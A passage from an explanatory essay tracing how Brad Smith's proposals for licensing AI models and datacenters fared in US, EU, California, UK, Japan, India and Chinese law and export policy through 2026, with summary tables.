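That threshold left out most of the sites Smith had in mind. The 10,000 chips in the example sustain 10^19 operations a second. Even if their theoretical maximum were three times higher, the cluster would have only 30% of the computing power that triggered a report. Yet it could complete a reportable training run in four months. A cluster exactly at the threshold could in theory finish the same run in about 12 days. The report also did not cover security at the site, which was the first condition for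 Smith's license. The reporting requirement ended with the rest of the order in January 2025.

Customer checks came a little closer to becoming law. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, make foreign resellers do the same, and certify their procedures every year. They would also have to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The idea came partly from an order Trump signed on January 19, 2021, to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers.

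The department did not finish the rule before Biden left office and does not seem to have finished it since. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use American chips remotely, but the Senate did not pass it in that Congress.

California's legislature adopted the most complete version of Smith's datacenter duties in August 2024, in a bill called SB 1047. The bill applied mainly to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered anyone who operated a cluster of at least 10^20 operations a second. When a customer wanted enough computing to train a covered model, the operator would have had to:

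- find out who the customer was, what the business purpose was and who was paying;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- keep records of the customer's access;
- be able to shut down the customer's computing promptly.

The last duty was close to Smith's datacenter brake but covered a wider range of dangers, because it applied even to models that did not control a power grid. Operators would have had to follow these rules and answer to the state's attorney general if they broke them, but they would not have needed a license to start operating.

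Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He argued that it focused on the largest and most expensive models even though smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether people used a model in risky settings. Smith had raised the same difficulty with his academic, and it applies to any rule based on compute. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the threshold but dropped the customer checks and the shutdown requirement. The veto therefore seems to have affected the datacenter duties more than how models were chosen.

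### Security conditions on chips

Export policy came closer to Smith's idea of letting chips go to trusted datacenters in countries that worried the government. In September 2024 the Commerce Department created a similar program, which let a foreign datacenter receive chips without a separate license for each shipment if it passed a security review.

In January 2025, during Biden's last week in office, the department issued a far larger rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. American cloud companies could get a general authorization to build datacenters abroad if they met standards for cybersecurity, physical security and staff. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing in the United States and certain close allies, and could place no more than 7% in any other single country, such as India. The rule also required a license to export the weights of the most powerful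 closed models.

This rule came closer than any other American rule to licensing both the model and the datacenter, but it applied only to exports, so the Iowa supercomputer would not have needed a license. In February 2025, Smith objected to the rule's limits on export quantities, which covered friendly countries such as Poland, Switzerland and Israel, but he supported its security requirements for datacenters. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it.

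The department has since set conditions case by case. Smith wrote in November 2025 that the department had licensed Microsoft to ship to the United Arab Emirates chips equivalent to about 60,000 of Nvidia's older A100s, under strict security safeguards. A January 2026 rule allowed exporters to apply to sell Nvidia's H200 chip in China if, among other conditions, the buyer screened its customers.

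These conditions can be as strict as those in a datacenter license, and they apply to foreign sites that an American licensing agency could not reach. But the government's power is greatest before the chips leave the country. A licensing agency could inspect a datacenter every year and stop it from operating, whereas the Commerce Department mostly relies on the buyer wanting more chips.

### Brakes and labels

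The European Union adopted something very like Smith's safety brake in its AI Act. The Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they act as safety components in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. People overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The safe-state requirement addresses the weakness in Smith's comparison with elevators, because a grid operator could not comply by switching off the AI system if that left the city dark.

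The EU's AI Act does not require datacenters to have a second safety brake, and the EU has postponed the Act's duties for AI in critical infrastructure until December 2027. In the United States, Montana passed a law in 2025 that requires a risk management policy when AI controls critical infrastructure.

Labeling requirements have fared better, probably because they are less demanding for companies. The EU's marking rule began to apply in August 2026, and California has a similar one for AI providers with more than a million monthly users. California also addressed a gap in Smith's content duty by requiring large online platforms, from January 2027, to detect records of a file's origin and show them to users. A platform that receives a Sora video with its C2PA record intact will have to tell viewers, which seven of the eight platforms in the *Washington Post*'s test did not do.

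### What Microsoft asked other countries for

Smith also proposed licensing outside the United States. Microsoft published versions of the Blueprint for several countries and changed the proposal to suit some of them.

| Element | India edition (2023) | Japan edition (2023) | UK edition (after the November 2023 AI safety summit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model license | Kept | Kept | In the chart; the text asks for "new regulations" |
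| New regulator | Kept | Kept | Not requested; existing regulators praised |
| Datacenter license | Kept | Kept | In the chart and for critical infrastructure; otherwise "obligations" |
| Reports of large computing use | Kept | Kept | Missing |
| KY3C | Kept | Kept | Kept |

The India and Japan editions repeat the licensing chapter nearly word for word. In the India edition, Smith's example flight to New York leaves from Delhi instead of Brussels, and he includes India's drug and aviation regulators among the agencies that would need AI experts. In the Japan edition, he adds that a screening system under Japan's economic security law might already apply to AI tools in critical infrastructure. This difference matters because a government with such a system could build on it to require safety brakes.

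Neither edition adapts the datacenter license to a country that mostly uses models made elsewhere. Both give Microsoft's facilities in Iowa as the example. A Japanese regulator could license the Azure sites in Japan that run GPT-4, but it would have no authority over the datacenter where OpenAI trained the model. It would have to rely on an American regulator to oversee training runs, and the United States had not created one.

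The UK edition is much softer. Smith wrote that powerful models should carry obligations "calibrated to model-level risk", and welcomed the British government's plan to leave AI to each sector's regulators. The chapter on governance does not mention Altman's testimony. But Smith did not withdraw the licensing proposal. The old chart is still there, and AI systems that control critical infrastructure would still need a licensed datacenter.

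This was probably tact. The UK government had already said it did not want a new AI regulator, so asking for one would have been awkward. Some of the text also seems to come from material for Europe, because a highlighted quotation promises tests "even before the AI Act is implemented", referring to an EU law.

### What those countries and others did

Japan's parliament passed an AI law in May 2025 that promotes research and lets the government investigate harmful uses and give guidance. The law does not require licenses or impose fines.

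India tried a permission requirement for two weeks. On March 1, 2024, shortly after Google's chatbot Gemini gave a controversial answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory to online platforms. It required them to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Start-up founders protested, and a minister said the advisory was aimed at large platforms. On March 15 the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement but still required platforms to warn users that such models could be wrong.

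The advisory lacked almost everything Smith thought a license needed. It set no threshold, so a student's chatbot and a successor to GPT-4 could both count as under-tested. It named no tests for developers to pass and no agency with the staff to run them. Its failure is therefore weak evidence against Smith's plan, but it does show how quickly a vague permission requirement can affect small developers.

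The United Kingdom relied on voluntary testing by its AI Security Institute, which many people in the industry regard as the best of its kind. The weakness of this arrangement became clear in 2026. ITPro's *Right now, your washing machine is subject to more safety rules* reports that Trump called on developers to stop sharing unreleased systems with the institute, and that Anthropic then did not let British officials examine its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Trump has reportedly reversed the ban. If Britain had required a license, Anthropic would have had to accept the tests or give up the British market.

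China had a form of prior approval before Smith testified. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public generative AI services capable of influencing public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Regulators had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. The assessments are as much about political content as dangerous abilities, so China is a poor test of the safety case for licensing. But the registrations suggest that a government can review many AI services if it employs enough people.

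The European Union passed the most demanding law of any democracy. Under its 2024 AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. In the example, the developer would cross the threshold on day 12 of a 116-day run, but would normally know from its own plans before the run began. The Commission would then have the advance notice that Smith put first on his list.

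After notifying the Commission, the developer must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. It can argue that its model is an exception. Microsoft signed the voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply, while Meta refused. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to restrict or withdraw a model.

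This is still not a license, because the developer can release the model without waiting for approval. Unlike under Biden's order, the regulator can act on what it learns. For a developer that wants to sell in Europe, the threat of having its model withdrawn from the market may work almost as well as a license, except when harm happens quickly or the weights are already public and can't be recalled.

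The threshold has become dated, as Smith expected. It is half the estimated computation for GPT-4, his example, so it covers that model. But by mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained at that scale, compared with the "1, or 2, or 10" that Smith described to senators. The Commission can raise the figure, and can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its abilities. That second power is the closest any of these laws comes to the capability threshold Smith wanted.

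| What Smith proposed | Nearest measure | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| License to release a highly capable model | Romney and colleagues' framework and bill; Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluation bill | Not passed |
| Notice of large training runs | Biden's reports above 10^26 operations | Revoked in January 2025 |
| | EU notification above 10^25 operations | In force |
| Testing before release | Agreements with the Commerce Department's AI center | Voluntary |
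| | EU duty to evaluate models | In force |
| New regulator | New York's office for frontier developers | Law takes effect in January 2027 |
| Datacenter license | Security conditions on chip exports | Applied case by case, abroad only |
| Reports of large computing use | Biden's reports on large clusters | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Customer checks | Commerce Department's 2024 proposal | Apparently never finished |
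| | California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Safety brakes | EU "stop" requirement for high-risk AI | Postponed to December 2027 |
| Content labels | EU and California marking rules | Began to apply in August 2026 |

Smith still wants the government to check frontier models before release. In July 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that Washington had been right to act on its security concern about Fable and that such models need assessment first, but he complained of "regulation without transparent or complete rules" (Nusca, 2026). *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on a BBC podcast in October he also asked for emergency brakes on AI that controls critical infrastructure, including in the cloud, and for a legal duty to tell victims when an AI agent breaks into their systems. He said the biggest question was whether government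 evaluators should sign off frontier models before release, and he compared this with certifying aircraft, as he had in 2023. He described the White House accord as a good step that was no longer enough. A required sign-off would in effect be a license to deploy, but press accounts of the interview mention neither a datacenter license nor KY3C. That same weekend, according to ITPro, Nadella wrote that companies should be able to audit AI systems independently and should contain them from the start, and that "a model provider's assurances do not relieve us" of responsibility.
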